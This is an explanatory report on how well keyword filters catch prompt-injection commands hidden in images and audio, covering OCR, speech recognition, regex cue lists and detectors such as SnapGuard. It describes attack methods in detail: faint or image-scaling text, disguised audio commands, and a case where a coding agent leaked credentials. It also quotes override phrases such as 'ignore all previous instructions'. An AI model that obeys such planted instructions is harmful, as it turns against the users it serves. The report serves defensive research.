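# How reliably keyword filters block dangerous commands hidden in images and audio

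## What a keyword filter is and what it is meant to stop

A keyword filter flags text that contains a listed word, phrase or pattern. Developers of AI systems use such filters, among other things, against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material a model processes so that the model serves the attacker instead of the user. The material is often a web page or an email. Current models also process images and audio, so attackers can plant instructions in a photograph, screenshot, voice recording or video, which is called multimodal prompt injection. To check for these instructions, software must first convert the image or recording into text that the filter can compare with its list.

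How much protection a keyword filter gives depends on each step between receiving an image and raising an alarm, and on what the model can do if an attack gets through.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, say their own company, Preamble, discovered the weakness in May of that year and disclosed it to OpenAI. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that sends a language model an instruction to score a CV against the recruiter's requirements, followed by the CV itself. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to disregard what came before and approve the application, and if the model complies, it has treated data as an instruction.

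This is possible because the model receives both in one stream. The US standards agency NIST (2025) compares the flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form field that expects a name or a number. Database engineers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database doesn't run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a comparably complete fix, which leaves developers with measures that lower the risk.

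Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often confuse the terms; Willison (2024) complained of people who wrote "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce content it should refuse, whereas in a prompt injection the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. NIST, however, also uses "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user supplies the hostile text, and calls planted instructions "indirect". The indirect kind matters for a filter on incoming images and recordings. Jailbreaking and prompt injection techniques overlap, because an attacker can plant a jailbreak in a web page to displace the system developer's instructions.

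What a filter should look for depends on whether the attack is a jailbreak or an injected task. A jailbreak tends to aim at recognisably forbidden content, such as instructions for making a bomb. In *VPI-Bench*, a set of test attacks on agents, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out that most existing guard models address jailbreaks, whereas injected tasks imitate a user's normal operations. Forwarding an email or deleting a folder is not suspicious in itself.

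McHugh and colleagues write that basic filters can often detect openly worded injections, such as those that tell a model to ignore all previous instructions. David C advises wariness towards any defence that blocks known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword them endlessly. Both can be right, since their disagreement is largely about which attackers to expect.

### Instructions in images and sound

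A filter on typed text checks the message sent with an image but not the image itself. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give the example of a user who sends a harmless message asking for help with the assignment in a photo, when the photo contains a written request for the synthesis of a dangerous compound. The forbidden words never enter the text that the filter checks, but the model reads them in the photo. This is strictly a jailbreak, since the user is the attacker, but a third party can exploit the same gap. In *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of its list of risks, the security organisation OWASP describes an attack in which a malicious prompt, placed in an image that accompanies harmless text, changes what the model does. McHugh and colleagues say that audio streams and doctored video transcripts can also carry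 such prompts.

In July 2026, the academic ASSET Research Group demonstrated the same route through a software project, according to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026). The group submitted an ordinary-looking code change together with an image and a configuration file. The configuration file pointed to the image as a source of project conventions, and the image contained the malicious instructions. A human reviewer is likely to read the code and skip the image. Later, while working on an unrelated task, an AI coding agent opened the image, followed the instructions, read the project's secret credentials and wrote them into the source code in disguised form. A text check on the submission would have covered the reference to the image but not the instructions inside it.

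Models follow instructions written in pictures often enough to matter. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed text in photographs that told GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, to output a set phrase and not describe the photograph. With large, brightly coloured lettering, twelve wordings succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. The best configuration that also kept the text inconspicuous to people succeeded 64% of the time. No attempt worked at the smallest lettering size tested, but 303 of 800 worked at three times that size. An attacker who relies on written words therefore has to keep them legible to the model, which means other software may also be able to read them and check them against a keyword filter.

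### What changes when the model is an agent

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by clicking, sending messages or running commands. NIST describes a loop in which a program prompts the model, processes the output (for example, by calling a function the model selected) and puts the result into the next prompt. Each turn of the loop can bring in outside material, which may contain planted instructions.

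A successful injection against a chatbot produces a bad answer, which the user may notice and discard, but against an agent it can cause an action that may be over before anyone looks. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks an agent to answer the emails that came in overnight, and one of them misleads the agent into finding the user's bank statements and sharing them with the attacker. David C's rule for the upper limit of the damage is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

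A browser-use agent operates only web pages. A computer-use agent operates a whole computer through its screen, often with access to files and the command line, so it can issue system-level commands, which are instructions to the operating system such as deleting a file or running a program. An injected order to delete files is therefore a serious threat if it reaches a computer-use agent, but a browser-use agent cannot carry it out. Many useful agents meet the three conditions that, according to Bhattarai and Vu, together make an agent dangerous to its owner: they take in untrusted material, can read private data, and can act on the outside world.

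The software around the model, called the harness, also affects the outcome because it determines which files the model can read and which guardrails apply. In the code-review demonstration, Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets when it ran inside the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity, but inside Anthropic's Claude Code it read the same planted convention and refused. Malwarebytes reports that the harness made more difference than the choice of model.

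In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen attackers make significant use of prompt injection, but that has begun to change. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

### The filter as a chain of stages

Between an image and a deleted file there are five stages.

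1. Input: the agent takes a screenshot, or receives an image or a recording.
2. Extraction: software converts it into text. For images this is optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the text in a picture into characters; for audio it is speech recognition.
3. Matching: the filter compares the extracted text with its list. A word or phrase that the filter treats as a sign of attack is a cue.
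4. Decision: a rule determines whether the matches add up to an alarm, and what follows from one. The system may block the input, ask the user for confirmation or merely keep a record.
5. Action: if the input passes, the model processes it and the agent acts.

*SnapGuard* (2026), a detector for agents that work from screenshots of web pages, adds a second check to such a chain. It inverts the light and dark of a screenshot, runs OCR on the result and looks for wording that urges an action. Unlike a pure keyword filter, it also measures how much the image varies from point to point, on the theory that planted content tends to be abnormally smooth. It uses a collection of harmless screenshots to set the threshold for "abnormal". It then combines the two signals into one risk estimate and, if the estimate is high, blocks the screenshot before it reaches the agent.

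Much of what can go wrong in this chain has two causes. The first is that errors at an early stage carry through to the end. If OCR recovers the planted text from only 80 of 100 malicious images, even a perfect list of cues has nothing to match in the other 20. The second is that the filter checks the OCR transcript, while the model receives the image itself. Where the two readings differ, the filter may pass a text quite unlike the one the model follows.

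A keyword check can screen what enters the agent, or it can sit between stage five and the operating system and examine each command the agent proposes before it runs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that companies deploying agents validate both inputs and outputs, and that they use isolated environments and minimal access rights. An output check has a narrower task than an input check, because it only has to decide whether a particular command is acceptable, not whether a paragraph in a screenshot is an attack. It can make that decision the same way whether the attack arrived as a picture or as speech. However, it acts only after the model has taken in the attacker's text, and it covers only harm that takes the form of a command.

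Bhattarai and Vu describe a strict version in three steps. The model proposes an action from a fixed vocabulary, a separate program with no language model in it allows or denies the proposal, and a trusted component carries out the action if it is allowed. Persuasive text can change what the model proposes but can't influence the program that decides. A plain list of forbidden commands is a similar but much less strict design. David C also prioritizes limiting actions over trying to keep malicious content away from the model.

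### Three rates

Researchers report three figures when they test these defences. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise one. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the model or agent does what the attacker wanted.

Suppose a tester sends an agent 1,000 screenshots, of which 100 contain an attack and 900 are harmless. The filter raises an alarm on 70 of the attacks and on 18 of the harmless screenshots, and blocks all of these. The detection rate is 70 out of 100, or 70%. The false alarm rate is 18 out of 900, or 2%. Thirty attacks reach the agent, which carries out 24 of them, so the attack success rate is 24 out of 100, or 24%. (Dividing by the 30 that got through would give 80%, so it pays to check which denominator a study uses.)

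If the same agent carries out 40 of the 100 attacks with the filter switched off, then the filter has caught 70% of the attacks but reduced the successful ones only from 40 to 24, or by two fifths. The model would have ignored 54 of the 70 attacks the filter caught. This can easily happen if the crude attacks that trip a filter are also the ones that models have learned to resist. NIST raises a related concern that detectors built from language models may fail on the same inputs as the models they guard. A high detection rate is therefore weaker evidence of protection than it seems, unless the tester also reports how many attacks succeed with and without the filter.

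Cao and colleagues count attempted and completed attacks separately, because an agent may start on a malicious task and then fail to finish it.

### Four sample inputs

Four invented inputs, three hostile and one harmless, cover most of the difficulties that a keyword filter meets.

A screenshot might contain a line of text telling the agent to run a command that deletes the user's files. This is an explicit instruction, meaning it openly tells the model what to do, and it calls for a system-level command. A computer-use agent that complied would delete the files even though the user had asked for something else. A browser-use agent would have no way to delete them.

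(b) A web page displays the notice "your session has expired" above a sign-in button that leads to a page the attacker controls. An agent that takes the notice for a routine interruption clicks the button and may then enter the user's password. NIST lists redirection to fake log-in pages among the uses of prompt injection. Genuine websites display the same wording every day, so only the button's destination is deceptive. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of trust also used in phishing emails.

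(c) Someone has written a false finding of disease on a medical scan. A model that describes the scan may repeat the finding in its report, and a doctor may act on it. The false report can cause harm without any command running or anyone clicking on anything. This is a borderline case of prompt injection because the text gives the model false information, not an instruction.

(d) A page from a software manual, in a chapter on freeing up disk space, contains exactly the same deletion command as (a). The user asks the agent to explain the page, and the agent does so without deleting anything. The two cases differ in who put the command there and whether the surrounding words are addressed to the agent or to someone learning to use a computer.

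## Extracting the words from an image or a recording

Extracting the deletion command in sample (a) from its screenshot takes three steps. First, the system prepares the image, often by shrinking, cropping or compressing it. An OCR program then finds the areas that contain text and converts them into characters. Finally, it joins the pieces in what appears to be the right order and passes the result to the matcher. A recording goes through much the same steps, with speech recognition in place of OCR.

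The agent's model usually works from the image or sound itself, so it may pick up words that the OCR or transcription program misses, and vice versa. A planted command that only the model picks up passes the filter, while one that only the program picks up causes, at worst, an unnecessary alarm.

### What the OCR program hands over

Traditional OCR programs such as Tesseract recognise writing character by character. Many developers now use vision-language models instead, which process images and text together and can interpret a page's layout. The choice affects the text that the keyword filter receives. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters in single-page documents and had 15 systems transcribe them. When the inner letters of English words were scrambled, the two traditional programs never restored the original spelling. olmOCR-2,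 a model specialised in reading documents, restored 59% of the scrambled words, the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-4B restored 27%, and Gemini 3 Flash restored none.

If an attacker misspells a word on the filter's list, traditional OCR reproduces the misspelling and an exact match misses it, although the agent's model may well interpret the word as intended. An OCR model that silently corrects spelling would give the matcher the listed word, but garbled words also disturb the transcription of their neighbours. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the error rate on the words that Lee and colleagues had left unaltered rose to 7.3 times its level on clean pages, against at most 2.7 times for the traditional programs. The filter can therefore miss a correctly spelled word on its list because the words around it are garbled.

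Models extract clear lettering well. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), most vision-language models returned the instructions overlaid on an image more than 80% of the time. However, a model used for OCR can obey the text it should copy. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted commands in documents and asked three models to copy the commands without obeying them. When the document was typed text and the command was to replace the answer with a fixed phrase, Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed in 89 of 90 cases. When the documents were page images, it copied 67% to 76% of the commands, depending on the kind of command, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite copied 91% to 98% and GPT-5-nano 37% to 54%. Some of these failures may have come from models disobeying the request to copy rather than misreading the text, but either way the keyword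 matcher has little text to check.

A PDF contains embedded text as well as a visible page, and the two can differ. A detector that inspects only the embedded text may miss an attack in the rendered page, according to *CrackedPDFs* (2026), while one that relies on OCR alone may miss content hidden in the file's underlying objects. The filter therefore has to extract text from both the file and the rendered page if the agent can read both.

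### Words that only one system reads

Software can easily read text that people overlook. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, a post by Chaikin and Sahib that the browser company Brave published in October 2025, describes instructions written in faint light blue on a yellow background. When a user of Perplexity's rival browser Comet took a screenshot of the page and asked about it, the assistant treated the hidden words as commands. Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet extracted the words with OCR and passed them to the model without separating them from the user's question, but they couldn't confirm this because Comet's code isn't public. If they are right, a keyword filter could have searched the extracted text before it reached the model.

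How faint an instruction can be and still work depends on the model. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions at the top of document images and asked models ordinary questions about the documents. They counted an attack as successful only if the model called the exact tool the attacker wanted, with the exact details. With the lettering on a black strip, the attack succeeded 47% of the time against both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 85% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the strip nearly matched the colour of the page, the attack never worked on GPT-5.5 or Claude, but it still worked on Gemini 77% of the time. A filter that protects Gemini therefore needs OCR that can read text with very low contrast, and SnapGuard's step of inverting light and dark may help. A developer who switches models may also need to switch OCR programs.

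A filter that checks the original image can miss text that appears only after the system shrinks the image for the model. Systems that shrink images calculate each pixel of the small version from one or more pixels of the large one. An attacker who knows how a system does this can make a picture that looks harmless at full size but displays instructions once shrunk. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes successful attacks on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant, and on the AI service Genspark. In one test, an image caused Gemini's command-line tool to send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The tool didn't ask for confirmation because the default settings for a connected service approved every action automatically.

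Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image to the user while the model received a smaller version. An OCR filter that reads the original upload would, like the user, miss text that appears only in the smaller version. Trail of Bits, a security company, advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least to show users exactly what the model receives. By the same reasoning, a filter should read the image after resizing.

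The filter may also need to read the original image if any part of the system uses it, because resizing can remove text as well as reveal it. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images in which text in sharp outlines lay over different text in soft shading. People could read both. At 512 by 512 pixels, six commercial models mostly read the outlined text nearly as well as people did, but almost never extracted the shaded text in full. At 64 by 64 pixels, the models could read only the shaded text. Few systems shrink images that far, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than that it is common. The abstract of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat Europe conference, extends the warning to audio transformations and other preprocessing.

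*Making MLLMs Blind* (2026) lists tiny, partly covered, handwritten and decorative text among the kinds that models often fail to read. Attackers can also target the OCR program itself. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) covers changes to an image that are too slight for a person to notice but alter the text a model-based OCR system returns. If the agent's model still read the original words, such a change would defeat a keyword filter because the filter would be given the wrong text to check.

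### How far an attacker can degrade the text

An attacker might try to escape OCR by making the text smaller, blurring it or turning it sideways, but the model has to be able to read it too. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) measured how quickly such changes make the attack less effective. They drew 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. For comparison, they gave each model the same requests as typed text. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained anything useful for the harmful purpose.

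Attack success rate, in percent:

| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |
| Image, 6-pixel font | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| Image, 8-pixel font | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| Image, 10-pixel font | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| Image, 20-pixel font (font-size test) | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
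| Image, 20-pixel font (distortion test) | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| The same, moderate blur | 5.5 | 14.9 | 73.5 | 38.3 |
| The same, heavy blur | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |
| The same, rotated 30° | 6.1 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| The same, rotated 90° | 4.8 | 9.2 | 39.9 | 18.2 |

Success rises steeply between 6 and 10 pixels and then levels off, presumably because the models can read the text from about that size. Moderate blur makes little difference, whereas heavy blur nearly eliminates the attack on Claude and cuts it by almost two thirds on Mistral. Rotation roughly halves the rate for Claude, Mistral and Qwen. (Balakrishnan and colleagues describe Claude as relatively stable under rotation, but their own figures show a fall from 18% to between 8% and 9%.)

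Text too degraded to read is thus mostly harmless, which limits how far an attacker can go to escape OCR. But Mistral and Qwen still complied with about a quarter of the requests under heavy blur. The experiment didn't include an OCR program, so it doesn't show how much of the text that still worked would have reached a keyword matcher.

These were jailbreaks, and the models had no other task competing with the text in the image. Chen and colleagues tested attacks that had to compete with a user's question, and found a similar pattern for two of their three models. With an 8-pixel font, the success rate fell from 47% to 5% on GPT-5.5 and to 7% on Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 85% to 76% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moving the text from the top of the image to the centre lowered the rate to zero on GPT-5.5, 18% on Claude and 63% on Gemini, so an attacker can't simply put the text wherever OCR is least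 likely to find it.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which images would succeed. They used an embedding model, which turns a text or an image into a list of numbers (a vector) so that similar content gets similar vectors. They scaled the vectors for the image and for the typed request to the same length and calculated the distance between them:

d = ‖ image vector − text vector ‖

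A small distance means that the embedding model treats the picture much like the typed words. Across the twelve font sizes tested, the correlation between distance and attack success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the embedding model and the target. Much of this correlation seems to come from the smallest fonts, since success levelled off at about 10 pixels while the distance mostly kept falling. The measure is also hard to use in a filter, because it requires the attacker's original text and a filter has only what the OCR program recovered.

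Defenders can deliberately degrade images. Chen and colleagues halved the resolution of their attack images and then enlarged them again, which reduced the attacks' success rate to 4% on GPT-5.5 and 25% on Claude but left it at 57% on Gemini. But degrading an image may also make the model misread legitimate content. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B followed fewer planted commands when the page images were coarse, but its score for answering ordinary questions about the pages fell from 48.7 to 42.2 at the coarsest setting.

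### Giving the transcript to the model

OCR can also serve as a defence without a keyword list if the system gives the agent's model both the image and the transcript. Chen and colleagues tried three versions. In each, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, transcribed the image's text, and the agent's model then received the user's question, the image and the transcript.

- Filtered OCR: GPT-5-mini looked for injections and left them out of the transcript.
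- Filtered OCR with a warning: the system also told the agent's model not to follow any instruction that appeared only in the image.
- Unfiltered OCR between notices: GPT-5-mini left everything in, and the system placed a notice before and after the transcript saying that it was untrusted data and that the model should not follow instructions in it.

The table also includes a version without OCR, in which the system only told the model to treat text in images as data. Each figure is the percentage of 100 attacks that succeeded.

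| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Instruction to treat image text as data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| Filtered OCR | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| Filtered OCR with a warning | 32 | 3 | 16 |
| Unfiltered OCR between notices | 21 | 6 | 5 |

Leaving the attack in the transcript worked better than taking it out. Chen and colleagues don't explain this result, but the set-up suggests two reasons. First, filtering cleans only the transcript, so the model still reads the command in the image. The unfiltered transcript repeats the command where the system has labelled it as untrusted, which may help the model recognise the same words in the image as something to ignore. Second, filtering depends on GPT-5-mini spotting the injection. If it fails, the command reaches the agent's model in a transcript that has supposedly been cleaned, whereas the notices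 apply to everything in the transcript whether or not anyone has spotted an attack.

Part of the difference is due to the notices rather than the missing filter. In the fairer comparison, between the two versions that include a warning, the unfiltered transcript did better on GPT-5.5 and Gemini and slightly worse on Claude. The notices probably don't explain the whole difference, because the plain instruction without a transcript did worse than the unfiltered version on all three models. The wording differed between versions, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the two effects.

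Replacing an image with its transcript can also make a model more likely to obey a planted command. Liu and colleagues tested this with page images containing commands to add a marker to the answer or change its format. Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed 1.1% of the commands in the images and 41.8% in the OCR transcripts, even though the transcripts contained recognition errors and the system prompt said the document was untrusted. The model could often copy such commands from the images without following them. Models tend to give typed text more weight than text in a picture, as the first row of the results from Balakrishnan and colleagues also suggests for GPT-4o and Claude. Liu and colleagues used a small model and removed the image, so their finding doesn't contradict the one from Chen and colleagues. Still, a developer who runs OCR only to feed a keyword filter should test the effect of the transcript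 on the agent before passing it on.

Chen and colleagues developed their attack images against undefended models and did not adapt them to any of these defences. An attacker who knew about the transcript and the notices could tailor the text to them, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than the table shows.

### What a transcript of speech leaves out

Speech recognition keeps most or all of the words but discards the sound. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) notes that a transcript doesn't show whether the speaker whispered or sounded stressed, or whether the voice had flaws typical of synthetic speech. The paper puts the usual error rate on noisy speech at 8% to 12% of words. If each word had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a three-word phrase would be transcribed correctly about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Transcribing and checking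 speech also adds a delay that users notice in conversation. The paper estimates 180 to 220 milliseconds for transcription and another 50 to 100 for a model that checks the text, although a simple keyword match would add far less.

Their alternative is a classifier that works on the speech recogniser's internal representation of the sound, without waiting for the transcript. It caught 293 of 300 malicious clips and raised one false alarm on 647 harmless ones. The developers ran this test themselves, on English sentences that actors had recorded in a studio. Four of the seven clips it missed had significant background noise, so it could do considerably worse in a street or a restaurant.

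An ordinary transcript may also fail to show who spoke. Suppose someone asks a home assistant to turn up the air conditioning while a voice from a nearby loudspeaker tells it to switch off the burglar alarm. The owner could legitimately give either order, so the words alone don't show that the second came from a stranger.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 audio models with simulated tools on recordings of users' requests that had malicious commands mixed in. The commands were disguised in ten ways, for example as noise, in a dialect or in a foreign language. On average, the models followed the malicious command 49% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, at 69%. The attacks also reduced the share of legitimate requests that the models carried out from 76% to 25%.

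The defence that the team built compares voices before it looks at words:

1. A separation model splits the recording into a main track, which it takes to be the user, and a second track. If the second track is very quiet relative to the first, the system ignores it.
2. A speaker-recognition model turns each track into a vector and measures how similar the two voices are. The similarity needed to pass as the same speaker varies with the loudness of the second track, because quiet speech is harder to identify.
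3. Speech recognition transcribes the second track. The system checks that the text is long enough to be a command and doesn't consist of laughter, interjections or other sounds on a list.

The system blocks the input only if the second track is loud enough, comes from a different voice and contains meaningful speech. The third step uses its word list in the opposite way to a keyword filter, treating a match as a reason not to raise an alarm, and none of the steps checks whether the words are dangerous.

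The defence reduced the attacks' average success rate across the ten types from 49% to 14%. It worked well against commands disguised as background noise, whose success rate fell from 49% to 6%. The rate fell from 72% to 29% for commands in a foreign language, and from 42% to 20% for those at an altered speed. Two of the ten types used sound that people can't hear, and their success rates fell to 2% and 34%. On Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the only model used for this comparison, the defence also did better than two kinds of warning in the prompt, which take effect only after the model has processed the mixed sound.

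The defence's main weakness is background speech. The team played 200 harmless instructions against each of six kinds of background noise. The false alarm rate was between 0% and 1.5% at a station, in street traffic, on a bus and in a park, but it rose to 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting, because people talking in the background are also saying meaningful things. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant could then ask the user to confirm the request, but they acknowledge that frequent questions would be a nuisance. The defence is also less reliable if the attacker replays a recording of the user or clones the user's voice well, because the second track then sounds like the same person.

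## Matching the words against a list

The matcher receives a string of characters, which doesn't include the size or position of the words in the image, or who put them there, unless an earlier stage adds that information. Its results therefore depend on the entries in its list and on how closely a text must resemble an entry to count as a match.

### Strings, patterns and categories

The simplest entry is a fixed string, such as "ignore all previous instructions". The program searches the transcript for exactly those characters. Developers usually first convert the transcript to lower case and replace line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces. Replacing line breaks matters more for OCR than for typed text, because a phrase that runs onto a second line in a screenshot has a line break in the middle. The developer also has to decide whether an entry must match whole words. The Unix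 command for deleting a file is "rm", and searching for those letters anywhere in the text would also match "form" and "alarm".

A regular expression describes a whole set of strings in a compact notation. This one covers several ways of asking someone to delete files:

`\b(delete|erase|remove)\b(\W+\w+){0,5}\W+(files?|folders?)\b`

A single list entry can be a pattern that matches any of three verbs, including "delete" and "remove", followed by up to five other words and then "file", "files", "folder" or "folders". This pattern finds both "delete the files" and "remove all of the old folders". It misses "the files have to go", which has none of the verbs, and "wipe the disk", which has neither a listed verb nor a listed noun. It also matches "we will never remove your files", which isn't a request. Developers can write patterns that tolerate OCR mistakes, for instance by accepting the digit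 1 in place of the letter l. They can also allow a few wrong characters in any entry, but if they allow two, "relate" counts as "delete".

The third method groups cues into categories. The developer decides which kinds of wording are suspicious, such as requests for a password, and writes several strings or patterns for each kind. An alarm can depend on categories rather than individual entries, so a developer might allow an invitation to follow a link unless it is combined with a request for a password. Categories help people organise a list and understand its alarms, but the program still compares characters and will miss a request for a password if no pattern covers the wording.

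### The four samples against a short list

Suppose a developer writes a list with three entries:

- the fixed string "ignore all previous instructions"
- the regular expression above, for requests to delete files
- another regular expression, for the operating system's deletion command followed by the name of a file or folder

If OCR copies every word correctly, the four sample inputs produce these results:

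| Sample | Matching entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Screenshot telling the agent to run a deletion command | Deletion command | Attack caught |
| (b) False notice that "your session has expired" | None | Attack missed |
| (c) False finding written on a medical scan | None | Attack missed |
| (d) Software manual explaining the deletion command | Deletion command | False alarm |

The developer could add "session has expired" to catch (b), but the filter would then also stop the agent at every genuine notice with the same wording. A longer list would help even less with (c), because it would have to include the names of diseases and would then flag every scan on which someone had written a correct finding.

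The developer could partly fix (d) by requiring two matches, one for the deletion command and one for a phrase that addresses an AI agent. The manual would then pass, and (a) would still raise an alarm if the attacker used a listed form of address. But an attacker doesn't have to address the agent by name, since a plain "run this command" may work just as well.

### A detector built on cues

Four invented samples can't show how often each outcome occurs. SnapGuard, which appeared in April 2026, is the best documented of the cue-based detectors for screenshots. It combines text cues with a measure of how smooth the image is.

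To measure smoothness, the detector converts the screenshot to grey and calculates a gradient at each pixel, meaning how sharply the brightness changes there and in which direction. The size of the gradient is zero in a blank area and large at the edge of a letter. The smoothness score φ is the variance of these sizes over the whole image x:

φ(x) = mean of ‖∇x‖² − (mean of ‖∇x‖)²

If an image has four pixels with gradient sizes of 0, 0, 0 and 200, φ is 10,000 (the mean of the squares) minus 2,500 (the square of the mean), or 7,500. If the last gradient is 40 instead, φ is 300. A low score therefore means the image is unusually even. The developers set the threshold at 4,450 so that at most 5% of harmless images would fall below it. Two harmless examples scored 17,360 and 16,822, and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672.

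Evenness from any cause affects the score, so a sparse but legitimate page could also fall below the threshold.

To read the text, the detector runs the OCR program Tesseract twice, once on the original screenshot and once on a copy with every pixel brighter than 240 inverted, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose a page has faint lettering at 235 on a white background at 255. The inversion changes the background to 0 and leaves the lettering at 235, so the words stand out strongly. It doesn't help with lettering at 250, which changes to 5 against a background of 0. It also doesn't help if the lettering and background are both at 240 or below, because neither changes.

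The matcher receives the text from both the original and the altered version. In one example, OCR extracted only the ordinary wording of a government form from the original screenshot, but it extracted additional fragments from the altered one. Together, the two transcripts contained instructions to override the user's task.

The detector then looks for four categories of cues:

- Interaction triggers urge the reader to do something on the page, such as click.
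- Credential requests ask for passwords or other login details.
- Link invitations encourage the reader to follow a link.
- Control overrides tell the agent to set aside what the user asked for.

Appendix B.3 of *SnapGuard* lists the patterns for each category. *SnapGuard* contrasts this approach with exact keyword matching, arguing that the categories capture an instruction's purpose rather than its surface wording. This holds only for instructions whose wording matches one of the patterns. A clearer advantage is that a person can trace every textual match to a particular pattern and category, which is rarely possible with a trained classifier. Developers can also add a category without changing the rest of the system.

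Only control overrides use wording that a normal web page has little reason to contain. Shops, newspapers and banks constantly ask visitors to click, sign in and follow links. A detector that looks for these requests might catch sample (b), but it might equally flag the genuine page that (b) imitates.

### What the detector caught

The developers tested SnapGuard on 948 harmless and 2,185 malicious images, following an existing test collection, WAInjectBench. The detection rate was 66% and the false alarm rate was 9%. Both are simple averages across image types, so a type with few images counts as much as one with many.

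They also report an F1 score of 0.75. This measure combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

An F1 score of 0.75 at this detection rate implies a precision of about 0.88, the precision the two rates would give if attacks and harmless images were equally common. Attacks are far rarer on the web, so a much smaller share of alarms would be correct there.

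The results behind this average vary widely between attacks. The table compares the detector with GPT-4o, which the developers prompted to look for attacks in the same images. All figures are percentages.

| Type of image | SnapGuard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks detected** | | |
| EIA: commands in hidden elements of a page | 80 | 80 |
| Pop-up: false dialogue windows | 70 | 84 |
| WASP: posts by seemingly ordinary users of sites such as Reddit | 71 | 92 |
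| VPI-Bench, browser-use agents | 82 | 89 |
| VPI-Bench, computer-use agents | 81 | 93 |
| WebInject: imperceptible pixel changes to a page | 53 | 0 |
| VWA-emb: manipulated product images | 75 | 4 |
| VWA-shot: the same kind of attack in screenshots | 13 | 0 |
| **False alarms** | | |
| Harmless images containing text | 4 | 0 |
| Harmless screenshots | 14 | 0 |

GPT-4o did at least as well on each of the first five types, where the attacker relies largely on words, and raised no false alarms. Its average detection rate was nevertheless lower, at 55%, because it found almost none of the attacks that alter the picture itself. So the cue-based detector's lead over GPT-4o comes entirely from attacks that a keyword filter isn't designed to catch. (GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a current one might do better on either kind.)

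A false alarm rate of 14% on screenshots is high for an agent that takes a screenshot at nearly every step. Changing the threshold helps only to a limited extent. Across all thresholds, the detector had an AUC of 0.742, meaning it scores a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless image about 74% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a classifier that the developers trained on image embeddings reached 65%.

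### How much the cues contribute

To find out what each part was worth, the developers removed or replaced one at a time, a procedure known as ablation.

| Version | Detection rate (%) | False alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete detector | 66 | 9 |
| Without the smoothness score | 49 | 5 |
| Without contrast reversal | 57 | 8 |
| With the language model Llama-3-8B in place of the patterns | 37 | 18 |

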